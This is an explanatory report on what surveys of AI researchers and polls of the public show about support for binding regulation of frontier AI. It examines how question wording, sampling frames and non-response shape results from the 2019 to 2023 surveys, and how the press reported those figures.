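# What surveys of AI researchers show about support for binding regulation of frontier AI

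## What would count as support for binding rules

Surveys of AI researchers collect the views of people who build or study AI, often people who have published at large machine-learning conferences. Respondents estimate when certain capabilities will arrive and how dangerous the technology might become, and in some surveys they also say what governments should do about it. Their answers about government matter politically because legislators are deciding how far to regulate a technology that few of them know well, and a claim such as "most AI researchers support regulation" seems to report the judgement of people who do. Campaigners for regulation quote such claims, while opponents quote other surveys, or other answers from the same survey.

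The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and summarise contracts, whereas older systems did one job each. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers have looked for a numerical threshold to define it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Survey questions rarely include such a threshold. If a question mentions only "AI", one researcher may picture the newest model from OpenAI or Anthropic and another an airport face-recognition gate, so they may both answer yes while supporting rules for different systems.

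### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

Binding regulation means rules that a government can enforce with penalties. A current example is California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA policy database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model, and report any critical safety incident to a state office within 15 days. If it fails to report, or breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

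A voluntary commitment can require much of what a binding rule does, but it can't be enforced in court. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the other three. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*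 points out that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. A company that misses the auditor deadline pays no fine under the accord.

A binding rule can be less strict than a voluntary one. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The voluntary accord is therefore stricter on audits than the binding law. The European Union's AI Act is much stricter than California's law. Since August 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block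 market access* (2026). A survey that asks whether companies should submit to audits, without saying who would compel them, cannot distinguish supporters of the accord from supporters of a law.

Much of the disagreement is about whether legal requirements add anything to voluntary measures, and researchers who agree entirely about the dangers of AI can still disagree about this. California's legislators wrote in the statute's findings that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. Trump took the opposite view in September, praising the companies' "self-policing" and arguing that outsiders would struggle to get into models this complex.

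### Four kinds of survey question

Surveys of researchers since 2019 have asked different kinds of questions, and answering yes to some commits the respondent to more than answering yes to others. The table lists four kinds from least to most commitment, each with an invented example. In the top row, "AI safety research" means work on keeping AI systems from causing harm or escaping human control.

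| Kind of question | Typical wording | What a respondent in favour accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-priority | Should AI safety research get more priority than it now does, less, or the same? | More effort on a research topic, with no new duty for anyone |
| Pace | Should AI development go faster, slower or as now? | A preferred speed, by whatever means |
| General regulation | Should governments regulate AI? | Some role for the state, with the rule left blank |
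| Specific-rule | Should the law require a licence to train the most capable models? | A named legal duty, along with its costs |

A hypothetical respondent, Ines, works on image recognition at a university. She answers "much more" to the safety-priority question because she thinks her field spends too little on studying why its models fail. On pace, she picks "slower" because she suspects that companies in a race skip tests, but she would rather they slowed down by agreement among themselves. She says governments should regulate AI, with fraud and biased hiring software in mind. But she opposes licences because she thinks they would suit companies with large legal departments and shut out university groups.

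Ines's answers are consistent. More safety research costs somebody money, whereas a licence gives an official the power to stop a project, and she can want the research while distrusting the official. But an advocate of regulation could count her in three majorities for doing something about AI, a sceptic could count her among the opponents of licensing, and both would be telling the truth. Even a question about a specific rule measures support only for that rule as worded, so her opposition to licences doesn't settle her view of other duties. She might well accept a law that made companies test their models before release, or accept it with a $1 million penalty but not with a $10 million one.

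The table lists its rows in order of commitment, but support may not shrink from one row to the next. For example, a researcher can favour mandatory testing and also want faster development, believing that hospitals and banks will buy more AI once someone has tested it.

Polls of the American public have the same gaps. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 55% of respondents thought it would be good to slow AI development. That question was about pace, so the result doesn't show whether respondents wanted companies to slow themselves down or a government to make them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, a survey of 1,320 US adult citizens in June and July 2026, 68% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.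 That question was about regulation in general, so the 68% could include parents who want limits on chatbots for children as well as supporters of licences for frontier models.

### Who gets the invitation, and who answers

However well a survey's questions are worded, its results represent only the people it reaches. A sampling frame is the list from which a survey team draws the people it invites. American pollsters have good ones. For Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, they drew 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file. Nobody keeps a comparable register of AI researchers, so survey teams have to choose a substitute, such as a list of people who published at certain conferences. Such a list includes a doctoral student with one joint paper but omits an engineer who trains frontier models and publishes nothing.

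The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. When it is low, most of the people on the list have expressed no view at all, and the result depends on what one assumes about them. Suppose that a team invites a large group of researchers, that 15% answer, and that 70% of those who answer favour a rule. Write *s* for the unknown support among the silent 85%. Support in the whole group is then

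0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × *s* = 0.105 + 0.85 × *s*.

True support is 10.5% if none of the non-respondents favour the rule (*s* = 0) and 95.5% if all of them do (*s* = 1). Without an assumption about non-respondents, the survey shows only that support lies between those two figures. A majority of the whole group favours the rule only if *s* is above about 46%.

No one seriously expects non-respondents to be unanimous, so the extremes matter less than the 46% threshold. For the majority to disappear, support for the rule among non-respondents would have to be no higher than that, some 24 points below support among respondents. A gap of that size is not absurd if the invitation mentions risk or regulation, because people who already worry about those things have more reason to open it. The gap could also run the other way, with supporters too busy to reply. Non-response bias is the error that arises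 when people who answer differ in opinion from people who do not. A low response rate leaves room for this error but doesn't prove that it occurred. If non-respondents hold the same views as respondents, a 15% response rate is enough to get the answer right.

Inviting more people does not narrow the range of 10.5% to 95.5% if the response rate stays the same. If the team invites 1,000 people and 150 answer, the usual margin of error on the 70% is about 7 points either way. With 10,000 invitations and 1,500 answers, it falls to about 2 points, but it still accounts only for chance in who is sampled, not for who chooses to answer. For a 70% result to guarantee majority support among everyone invited, more than 71% of them would have to answer.

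Pollsters try to correct for non-response by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the population. AP-NORC (2026), a US polling centre, adjusts for age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Past vote is especially useful because it correlates strongly with political opinion and the actual result is public. A team that surveys AI researchers can compare those who answered with the full list on traits such as country, seniority or citations. But two professors of the same age in the same department may disagree completely about licensing, and no election result shows how the field divides. This kind of weighting reduces the doubt about non-response only to the extent that those traits correlate with opinions on regulation.

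### How the options move the answer

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question or the options it offers, while the subject stays the same. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) contains a clear case, because the institute asked about the same policy against different alternatives and published the full wording. The poll surveyed 1,007 likely voters in the United States on 10 and 11 June 2026, so it doesn't show what AI researchers think. Respondents came from online panels that people join by choice, not from a sampling frame like a voter file. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, though it describes its work as independent research and polling.

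In one question, voters chose between allowing data centres (the buildings full of computers that train and run AI) in their community with no AI-specific regulation and allowing no new ones there. They preferred the ban, 57% to 21%. Another question kept the ban's wording but changed the alternative to allowing data centres with "guardrails" on the AI systems inside them, such as safety requirements, security standards and transparency rules. Support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centres.

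Voters could have held the same views throughout and still produced that 19-point drop. In the pairing without safeguards, someone who accepted data centres but disliked unregulated AI could express that only by choosing the ban. The institute concluded that voters object above all to data centres without rules. That is a fair reading, but the guardrails option also mentioned retraining for workers, so some of those who switched may have cared more about jobs than about safety. Quoting the 57% alone would leave out that this majority depended on the absence of a middle option.

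The swing is larger when the question is about frontier AI itself. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 63% chose a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models.

In another pairing, voters preferred those mandatory measures to "no regulation" by 78% to 8%, but this was an easy comparison because few people in the real debate defend having no regulation. The institute also tested binding rules against voluntary ones, a harder comparison, by asking whether companies should be required to submit their most advanced models for government safety review before release or be allowed to choose. Voters preferred required review by 65% to 22%. This result is the poll's closest measure of support for binding rules over voluntary ones,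 because a voter who simply wanted somebody to check the models could have picked either answer.

The highest figures came from statements that carried no opposing argument. In one, 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Support was 71% for a bill to require safety tests before release, which the institute presented with the objection that it would slow innovation and give government too much control. The subjects differ, so the missing objection may not explain the whole 15-point gap. But the off-switch statement also didn't mention a law, a cost or who would have to pay it.

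## 2019 to 2022: the first surveys on governance and a direct question about regulation

Early surveys of AI researchers mostly asked for forecasts, such as the year when machines would outperform people at nearly all tasks. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey on governance, conducted in September and October 2019. The survey asked machine learning researchers whom they trusted to control advanced AI, what precautions their field should take, and how they would react if their employers took on military work.

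The team drew its sample from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. It emailed 3,030 people who had papers at the 2018 conferences, or who had papers at the 2015 ones and had taken part in a 2016 survey. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. Respondents were more likely to be doctoral students (33% against 20%) and to work in academia (80% against 68%) than a random sample of non-respondents whom the team looked up online. Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying level of response bias overall, at least on traits of this kind.

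### Precautions without a law

Of the 284 people who answered the safety-priority question, 68% wanted AI safety research to have more priority than it had at the time. Of these, 84 chose "much more" and 109 "more". Another 68 people chose "about the same", 15 wanted less and 8 didn't know. The question mentions governments only as an example of who might prioritize the research, alongside "the tech industry" and "the academic field".

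The definition of safety research also made it easy to say yes. It covered work on making systems robust, trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and most companies want those qualities in their products anyway. In the 2016 survey, only 47% had wanted more priority, but that survey defined safety research more narrowly, as work aimed mainly at reducing risks and not at making systems more capable. Zhang and colleagues accept that the new definition may explain the difference. (The 2016 survey was the first in what became the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, or ESPAI, a series that returned to the question in 2023.)

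Another item described a precaution, pre-publication review, in much more detail. It was defined as "a strong norm or policy" of discussing the ethics of publishing any work that might do harm. The lead and senior authors would have to take part, the discussion would last at least an hour, and it could end in a decision to withhold part of the research. Respondents were also told to consider how much of researchers' time the review would take. Of 373 people, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed that "Machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice pre-publication ...", which gives the 59% that the paper reports. About a third disagreed.

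The 59% is more informative than the 68% because these respondents accepted a specific burden on themselves. But an institution's own norm or policy would impose that burden, and governments appear in the statement as places that do research, not as lawmakers. Some respondents may even have favored review as a way to make legislation unnecessary.

Opinions were strongest on lethal autonomous weapons, which can pick targets and fire on their own once a human has activated them. About 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers' work on them, and another 16% somewhat opposed it. Zhang and colleagues then asked these opponents what they would do if their own organisation took up such research, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. The listed actions included avoiding the project, petitioning, protesting publicly and speaking to the media, but not asking a government to restrict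 the weapons. Respondents could also write in other answers.

None of the published questions asks whether governments should impose a binding rule on AI developers. The closest is an item about treaties. Respondents rated how important it was, over the next ten years, "for tech companies and governments to carefully manage" a list of issues, on a scale from 0 to 3. The item "develop treaties to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons" scored 2.47 on average, between "somewhat" and "very" important. Such a treaty would bind the states that ratify it, but it would cover weapons rather than frontier AI, and respondents could rate the issue as important without supporting any particular treaty text. The other issues mention no legal instrument. Preventing critical failures of AI systems, for example, scored 2.57, but because the question pairs companies with governments, supporters of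 either self-regulation or legislation could have given it a 3.

### What trust in an institution measures

For the trust question, respondents had to imagine that an organisation could "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", and rate how far they trusted it to do so "in the best interests of the public", from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Each respondent rated five organisations picked at random, so each average below is based on 100 to 131 ratings. The last column, added for this report, shows which of the organisations can make binding law.

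| Organisation | Average trust (0 to 3) | Can it make binding law? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 | No |
| An intergovernmental AI research body, similar to the physics laboratory CERN | 2.08 | No |
| European Union | 1.98 | Yes |
| Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups | 1.89 | No |
| United Nations | 1.74 | Mainly through treaties that states choose to join |
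| OpenAI | 1.50 | No |
| Google | 1.35 | No |
| Government of the country where the respondent works (outside the US) | 1.33 | Yes |
| US government | 0.94 | Yes |
| Military of the country where the respondent works (outside the US) | 0.83 | No |
| Facebook | 0.58 | No |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | Yes |

The two highest scores went to scientific bodies that can't legislate. Among the organisations that can, the EU scored about twice as high as the US government. This doesn't establish that respondents wanted European law on AI, because the question presupposed each organisation's power. Respondents did not say whether the EU should have that power, or whether it should use it to pass laws, fund research or set an example in its own purchasing.

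Low trust is just as hard to interpret. Two American researchers who fear state surveillance might both give the US government a low score, but one might oppose a licensing law because it would give officials more power, while the other might want a statute that limits what officials can do with AI. Low average trust in the government also did not come with much faith in self-regulation, since technology companies as a group averaged 0.98, almost the same as the US government.

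Polls of the general public show that people can want regulation and distrust the regulator at the same time. An article published by FIRE, a US free-speech group, reports on a survey in several countries. In every country except Taiwan, at least a plurality supported regulation by governments and technology companies together. The article also cites a Pew survey in which nearly six in ten US adults believed their government would not regulate AI adequately.

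### The 2022 question about regulation

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues put a direct question about regulation to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Their survey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), was called the NLP Community Metasurvey because respondents both gave their own opinions and predicted how many of their colleagues would share them.

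The survey targeted the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, in the previous three years. It drew 480 complete responses, but the published results cover only the 327 from the target group, or about 5% of that group. The team mostly advertised the survey through Twitter, mailing lists and conference flyers, and sent personal emails only to 568 of the most prolific authors, so the 5% is not quite a response rate. More than a third of respondents had heard of the survey on Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of ACL members, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents, compared with 26% of members.

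The statement on regulation read, "The development and deployment of NLP systems should be regulated by governments." Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral option, and respondents were instructed to pick a "weakly" answer if they had even a slight leaning. They could also say that the question was ill-posed, that they knew too little, or that they preferred not to answer.

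The reported 41% agreement combines "agree" with "weakly agree" and leaves out everyone who did not take a side. Of those who did, 59% therefore disagreed at least weakly. The paper shows the split between firm and weak answers only in a chart, so people who quote the 41% rarely know how much of it was weak agreement. For each statement in the survey, fewer than 20% of respondents declined to take a side. If the share here was close to that limit, only about 33% of all respondents agreed and about 47% disagreed, so opponents of regulation were not a majority of all respondents.

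The low coverage matters even more. A majority of the whole target group would agree if agreement among the 95% who did not take part were about 50.5%, less than ten points higher than among respondents. A difference of that size would not be surprising, because the sample leans so heavily towards Americans and Twitter users.

Michael and colleagues discuss the result under the heading "NLP researchers are skeptical of regulation". They meant the statement to be weak, so that anyone who supported any regulation of NLP would agree with it. On that reading, it is striking that 59% rejected it, but respondents' comments suggest that many read it differently. Some said their answer depended on whether the rule covered development or deployment, or on how the system was used. Others wondered whether general laws on data privacy or energy use counted.

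Because the statement covers both development and deployment, someone who would regulate a medical chatbot on the market but leave university experiments alone has no good answer to choose. That person might well choose "weakly disagree" despite supporting binding rules. Someone else might weakly agree because privacy law already applies to language data, and want nothing new. Michael and colleagues concede that the specific implications are hard to read, but still infer a general scepticism. That inference is reasonable as a description of their sample's attitude to the word "regulated", but it does not show what respondents think of any particular law.

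Respondents slightly underestimated support for regulation. Two in five supported it, but the average prediction was 35%, as Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) report in the peer-reviewed version of the paper. Respondents predicted in bands of 20 percentage points, and 31% of them chose the lowest, expecting that at most a fifth of their colleagues would agree.

The survey took place about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It asked about NLP systems in general, which include spell-checkers, translation software and small research models as well as the largest language models of the time, such as GPT-3. Some respondents who disagreed may have wanted to protect the field's ordinary work. The survey did not ask about frontier AI separately, so support for rules on frontier AI alone could have been higher or lower than 41%.

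### Regulation and catastrophe

The same respondents considered whether decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". 36% agreed, and respondents had predicted 37% on average. Some respondents found the comparison to nuclear war too extreme and said they would have agreed with a milder statement, so Michael and colleagues called the 36% an underestimate of serious concern. In the later version, they add that "plausible" can mean anything from possible to likely. 23% of respondents both agreed with the catastrophe statement and expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world overall.

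The published correlations give little support for the idea that the 36% who feared catastrophe made up most of the 41% who wanted regulation. Michael and colleagues list the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the questionnaire, on a scale where 0 means that two sets of answers are unrelated and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. The weakest correlation listed is 0.28, and the list does not include the one between catastrophe and regulation, which can therefore be no stronger than 0.28. Many supporters of regulation probably had other reasons, such as privacy or discrimination, and many who found catastrophe plausible did not think that governments should regulate NLP.

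### From the AI Index to the headlines

The press reported the figures in April 2023, when Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI included results from the metasurvey in its annual AI Index. By then ChatGPT was famous and the answers were almost a year old. In *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, published in Fortune, Bove (2023) wrongly described the respondents as "surveyed by Stanford" and, at one point, as "the Stanford researchers surveyed". The survey team came from New York University, the University of Washington and Johns Hopkins University, and the respondents were NLP authors from many institutions.

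Other journalists repeated the mistake or made it independently. Futurism and The Jerusalem Post both credited the survey to Stanford's institute. In May, Fortune (2023) called it "a Stanford University survey" of "A.I. and computer science researchers", a broader group than the NLP researchers surveyed. A press release from Atlas VPN, reprinted by IT-Online, correctly described an NLP poll by a team of American researchers, but claimed that over a third of "credible AI experts" believed that AI "will cause" a nuclear-level catastrophe, when the respondents had only called it plausible. At Fox News, Koberg (2023) was more careful, writing in *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* that the AI Index "highlights a study" of the NLP community.

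These reports presented the 36% as a warning. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, placed it just after a remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that it was "not inconceivable" for AI to wipe out humanity. Bove then mentioned the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month ban on creating more powerful systems. The metasurvey had no question on pausing or slowing AI, though a reader could easily conclude that the surveyed researchers leaned towards such a ban. Bove did not mention the 41%, which came from the metasurvey's only question on government action.

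The survey's report thus drew a conclusion from the 41% that points the opposite way from the headlines. Michael and colleagues described the 36% as "a substantial minority" whose concern might justify deeper discussion, but treated the larger 41% who supported regulation as evidence of scepticism. An advocate of regulation could report with equal accuracy that, before ChatGPT existed, two in five NLP researchers wanted governments to regulate their field, and an opponent could report that nearly two-thirds did not find an AI catastrophe on that scale plausible.

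## 2023: agreement on company practices, division on pace

In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, two surveys covered more advanced AI rather than language technology. In one, 51 hand-picked specialists rated safety practices for the leading companies and widely supported almost all of them. The other survey reached 2,778 authors from across the field. Most wanted more safety research, but they split three ways on how fast AI should progress.

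### Fifty things that labs should do

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, ran the smaller survey between 26 April and 8 May. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It defined "AGI labs" as organisations that say they want to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and added Microsoft and Meta because they do similar research. The survey therefore concerned frontier developers, a much narrower subject than the "NLP systems" of 2022.

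Respondents rated 50 statements about what these labs should do, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". All but one of the statements had majority support. On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. The table lists the practices closest to current proposals for regulation, and the one without majority support.

| AGI labs should... | Agree somewhat or strongly | Agree strongly |
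|---|---|---|
| assess risks extensively before deploying powerful models | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| commission third-party audits of powerful models before deployment | 98.0% | 84.3% |
| report accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs | 96.1% | 76.5% |
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| register training runs above a certain size with a state actor | 78.4% | 37.3% |
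| notify state actors before deploying powerful models | 72.5% | 25.5% |
| notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 42.1% | 10.5% |

Support for telling a government about a model in advance was weaker and much less emphatic. Nearly everyone backed reporting accidents to governments, so suspicion of governments can't fully explain the difference, although the statement on accidents gave a shared incident database as an example of how to report them. Telling rival labs in advance was even less popular. Respondents seem to have been more comfortable sharing news of failures than sharing plans. Schuett and colleagues deliberately left open which "state actor" would be appropriate, and they speculate that this uncertainty lowered support for registering training runs.

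The 25 respondents from labs agreed more with the 50 statements overall than those from universities or civil society did, but they agreed less with notifying a government before deployment. On that statement, lab staff averaged 0.5 on a scale from -2 to 2, compared with 1.0 for civil society and 1.5 for academics. Lab staff were the most supportive of letting researchers from rival labs examine models before release, so they did not object to outsiders in general. The groups are small, and the differences on these two statements are not statistically significant.

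### From "labs should" to "the law should"

None of the 50 statements says that a law should require the practice. The 98% support for audits therefore doesn't show how many respondents favored a binding rule rather than a voluntary arrangement, like the White House accord of 2026.

A law would also have to settle details that the survey left out. The audit statement doesn't define a powerful model or specify who may audit one and what happens if it fails. Schuett and colleagues suspect that such abstract wording raised agreement, but they call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug" because they wanted a foundation for more detailed work. In their simple model of how practices become law, companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on them, and legislators write the standards into law. They mainly meant the survey to help best practices emerge, but they add that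 regulators could use the results to decide which provisions to include, such as mandatory audits before deployment. The results can show a legislator who has already decided to regulate which duties specialists consider worthwhile, but they are much less useful for deciding whether to regulate.

Some of the specialists probably did want mandatory rules. Respondents could suggest practices missing from the list, and one suggestion was "mandatory interpretability standards" for labs, meaning rules on making a model's reasoning understandable to people. Another was that labs should be "forced" to combine several models of limited size instead of building one ever-larger model. The team also held a workshop for survey invitees, which only 21 attended. Participants pointed out that a lab might accept lower profits for the sake of safety only if its competitors did the same, which is a common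 argument for binding rules. They stressed enforcement, and some wanted outside pressure on labs, such as binding regulation. The published notes don't show how many participants shared any of these views.

### The effect of choosing experts by hand

Schuett and colleagues chose their 92 invitees by picking sectors, then organisations, then experts within each organisation, and finally adding individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise by publications and job roles, but also considered who was available and willing to take part. The 33 respondents who agreed to be named include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eleven people at Google DeepMind. Others work at the think tanks RAND and Brookings, the funder Open Philanthropy, and the centre that ran the survey. The results therefore reflect the views of specialists in AI safety and governance, some of whom are not AI researchers.

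Non-response is a minor problem, because 55.4% of the invitees answered. Fifty of the 51 respondents backed audits, so even if all 41 non-respondents had opposed them, 54% of the invitees would have supported them. Thirty-seven respondents agreed with notifying a government before deployment, so at least ten of the 41 non-respondents would have had to agree for a majority of all invitees to support it.

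The list is a bigger problem. The team concedes that it was probably biased towards people they knew and leaned strongly towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance. Researchers who think talk of AGI is a distraction are unlikely to have such a record, so even a 100% response rate would probably have missed most of them. The survey therefore can't show how common their view is among AI researchers generally.

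### More safety research, but no agreed speed

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a new round of ESPAI, a survey series that began in 2016. It emailed everyone it could find who had published in 2022 at one of five major AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and offered each person $50 to take part. Of 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 round drew on only two conferences and had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, presented the 2023 results in January 2024. A journal article with the same title by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues followed in October 2025 and covers both rounds.

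The team put most questions to random subsets of respondents to keep the questionnaire short. For the question on safety priority, the team defined AI safety research as any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" and not at improving their capabilities. They then asked, "How much should society prioritize AI safety research ..."

A smaller group received the question on pace, which read, "What rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make you ..." They were instructed to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." AI Impacts' results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives the full distributions of answers.

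| Question | Much less / much slower | Less / somewhat slower | As now | More / somewhat faster | Much more / much faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of safety research | 2% | 6% | 22% | 36% | 34% |
| Rate of AI progress | 4.8% | 29.9% | 26.9% | 22.8% | 15.6% |

The share who wanted safety research prioritised more, 70%, was close to the 68% found both in ESPAI's 2022 round and by Zhang and colleagues in 2019. The question referred to "society", which could mean universities, companies, charities or governments. The examples of safety research ranged from work on existential risk to "policy research about how to maximize the public benefits of AI", so a respondent could want more studies of AI policy without favouring any particular policy. Half the respondents also saw an example about reducing bias in AI models, which made no detectable difference to their answers.

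On pace, 34.7% of respondents preferred slower progress and 38.4% preferred faster. AI Impacts lists 675 responses, but the percentages fit a total of 646 exactly, so the team apparently excluded 29 people who chose "other". "Faster" led "slower" by only 24 people, which could easily be chance. But about three times as many respondents wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower.

### Why a preferred speed is not a vote on policy

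The instruction to assume that any change affects all projects equally removes one of the main objections to slowing down. Without that assumption, foreign competitors might overtake the companies of a country that restrains them, and a company that slows down alone might lose customers. Someone who chose "somewhat slower" may therefore oppose a national law that slows only domestic companies. Sceptics of a slowdown can point out that only about a third of respondents chose slower progress, even though the assumption should have made it easier to support.

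The question also does not specify how the speed would change, whether through less investment, a shortage of chips or a treaty. A respondent could prefer faster progress and still support mandatory testing.

The answers also don't measure support for a pause, because no option described a halt. "Much slower" is a poor substitute because the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of only six months, a tenth of the five years in the question. A supporter of the letter might reasonably have picked "somewhat slower".

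Many of the 70% who wanted more safety research evidently did not want slower progress. The team assigned questions at random, so both groups should resemble the whole sample. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress also wanted more safety research, they would account for only about 35 of the 70 percentage points. At least half of those who wanted more safety research must therefore have preferred the current speed or a faster one.

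None of the published ESPAI results covers government regulation. Respondents rated how much concern scenarios deserved, including misinformation, mass surveillance by authoritarian rulers and engineered viruses, but no published question was about whether a law should address any of them.

### A critic who declined to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Dietterich argues that almost any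 answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He would have preferred careful risk analysis, and policy to reduce the relevant risks.

The objection is strongest for the questions on long-run outcomes. The pace question doesn't assume that such machines will exist, although its phrase "humanity's future" may bring large dangers to mind. The definition of safety research refers only to "potential risks" and gives existential risk as one of several examples.

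Refusals like Dietterich's can still affect every result, because they remove people with a particular view from the sample. The effect on support for regulation is hard to predict. Several critics in the article worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and people who share that worry may well want governments to act. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also ignored her invitation, but only because she generally doesn't answer requests for work from strangers. She criticised the team for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences, whose authors might have different priorities for regulation.

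Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. Grace (2025) argues that a 15% response rate is typical or even high for a survey of this size, compared with 4% for a similar survey by a University College London team. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients would not have known that the survey covered extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so people quitting in protest could have caused little bias.

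### What the bias tests can detect

The strongest of these points concerns the 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing. Even if all of them had opposed giving safety research more priority, support would have fallen only from 70% to just under 60%. But about 15,000 people with working addresses never opened the survey, and their views could change the result far more. By the earlier calculation, a majority of the whole group supports more priority only if more than about 46% of non-respondents do. The lead on pace is much more fragile, since a difference of a few points among non-respondents could reverse it.

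Grace and colleagues checked whether respondents differed from non-respondents by looking up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women and highly cited authors were also under-represented, as were people in Asia, though to a lesser extent. Most of these traits did not correlate with forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive or how well it would turn out.

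This method can detect a skew in job, region or seniority and show whether it is likely to distort those forecasts, but it can't detect a difference in opinion between people with similar careers. The reported checks also don't cover the questions on pace or safety priority. The shortage of industry authors could affect the answers to both, because people whose employers build AI may have different views on how fast it should go.

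A second test is whether interest in the subject skewed the results. Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given it little or very little thought, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not create the 5% figure. But people who skipped the survey because they disliked its premise are not in the data, so the test can't show how their absence affected the results.

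Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably over-represented and that some people decline because of their opinions, but she thinks both groups are small. For the 2024 round, her team gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Twelve did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI. Twelve answers from tens of thousands of invitations are too few to estimate how common that motive was.

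The results of the 2024 round would allow a comparison with 2023, but AI Impacts does not seem to have published them. On 30 July 2025, Grace replied to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that they should be out soon. Three months later, her FAQ still described them as "coming soon".

### How the figures entered the debate

Press reports often stated ESPAI's findings more strongly than the answers support. Pillay (2024) wrote in TIME on 5 September that researchers' views vary widely but that "they all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". However, 30% of respondents thought this research should be prioritized no more than it already was. A reader could also take "the need to prioritize" as a call for government action, which was not part of the question.

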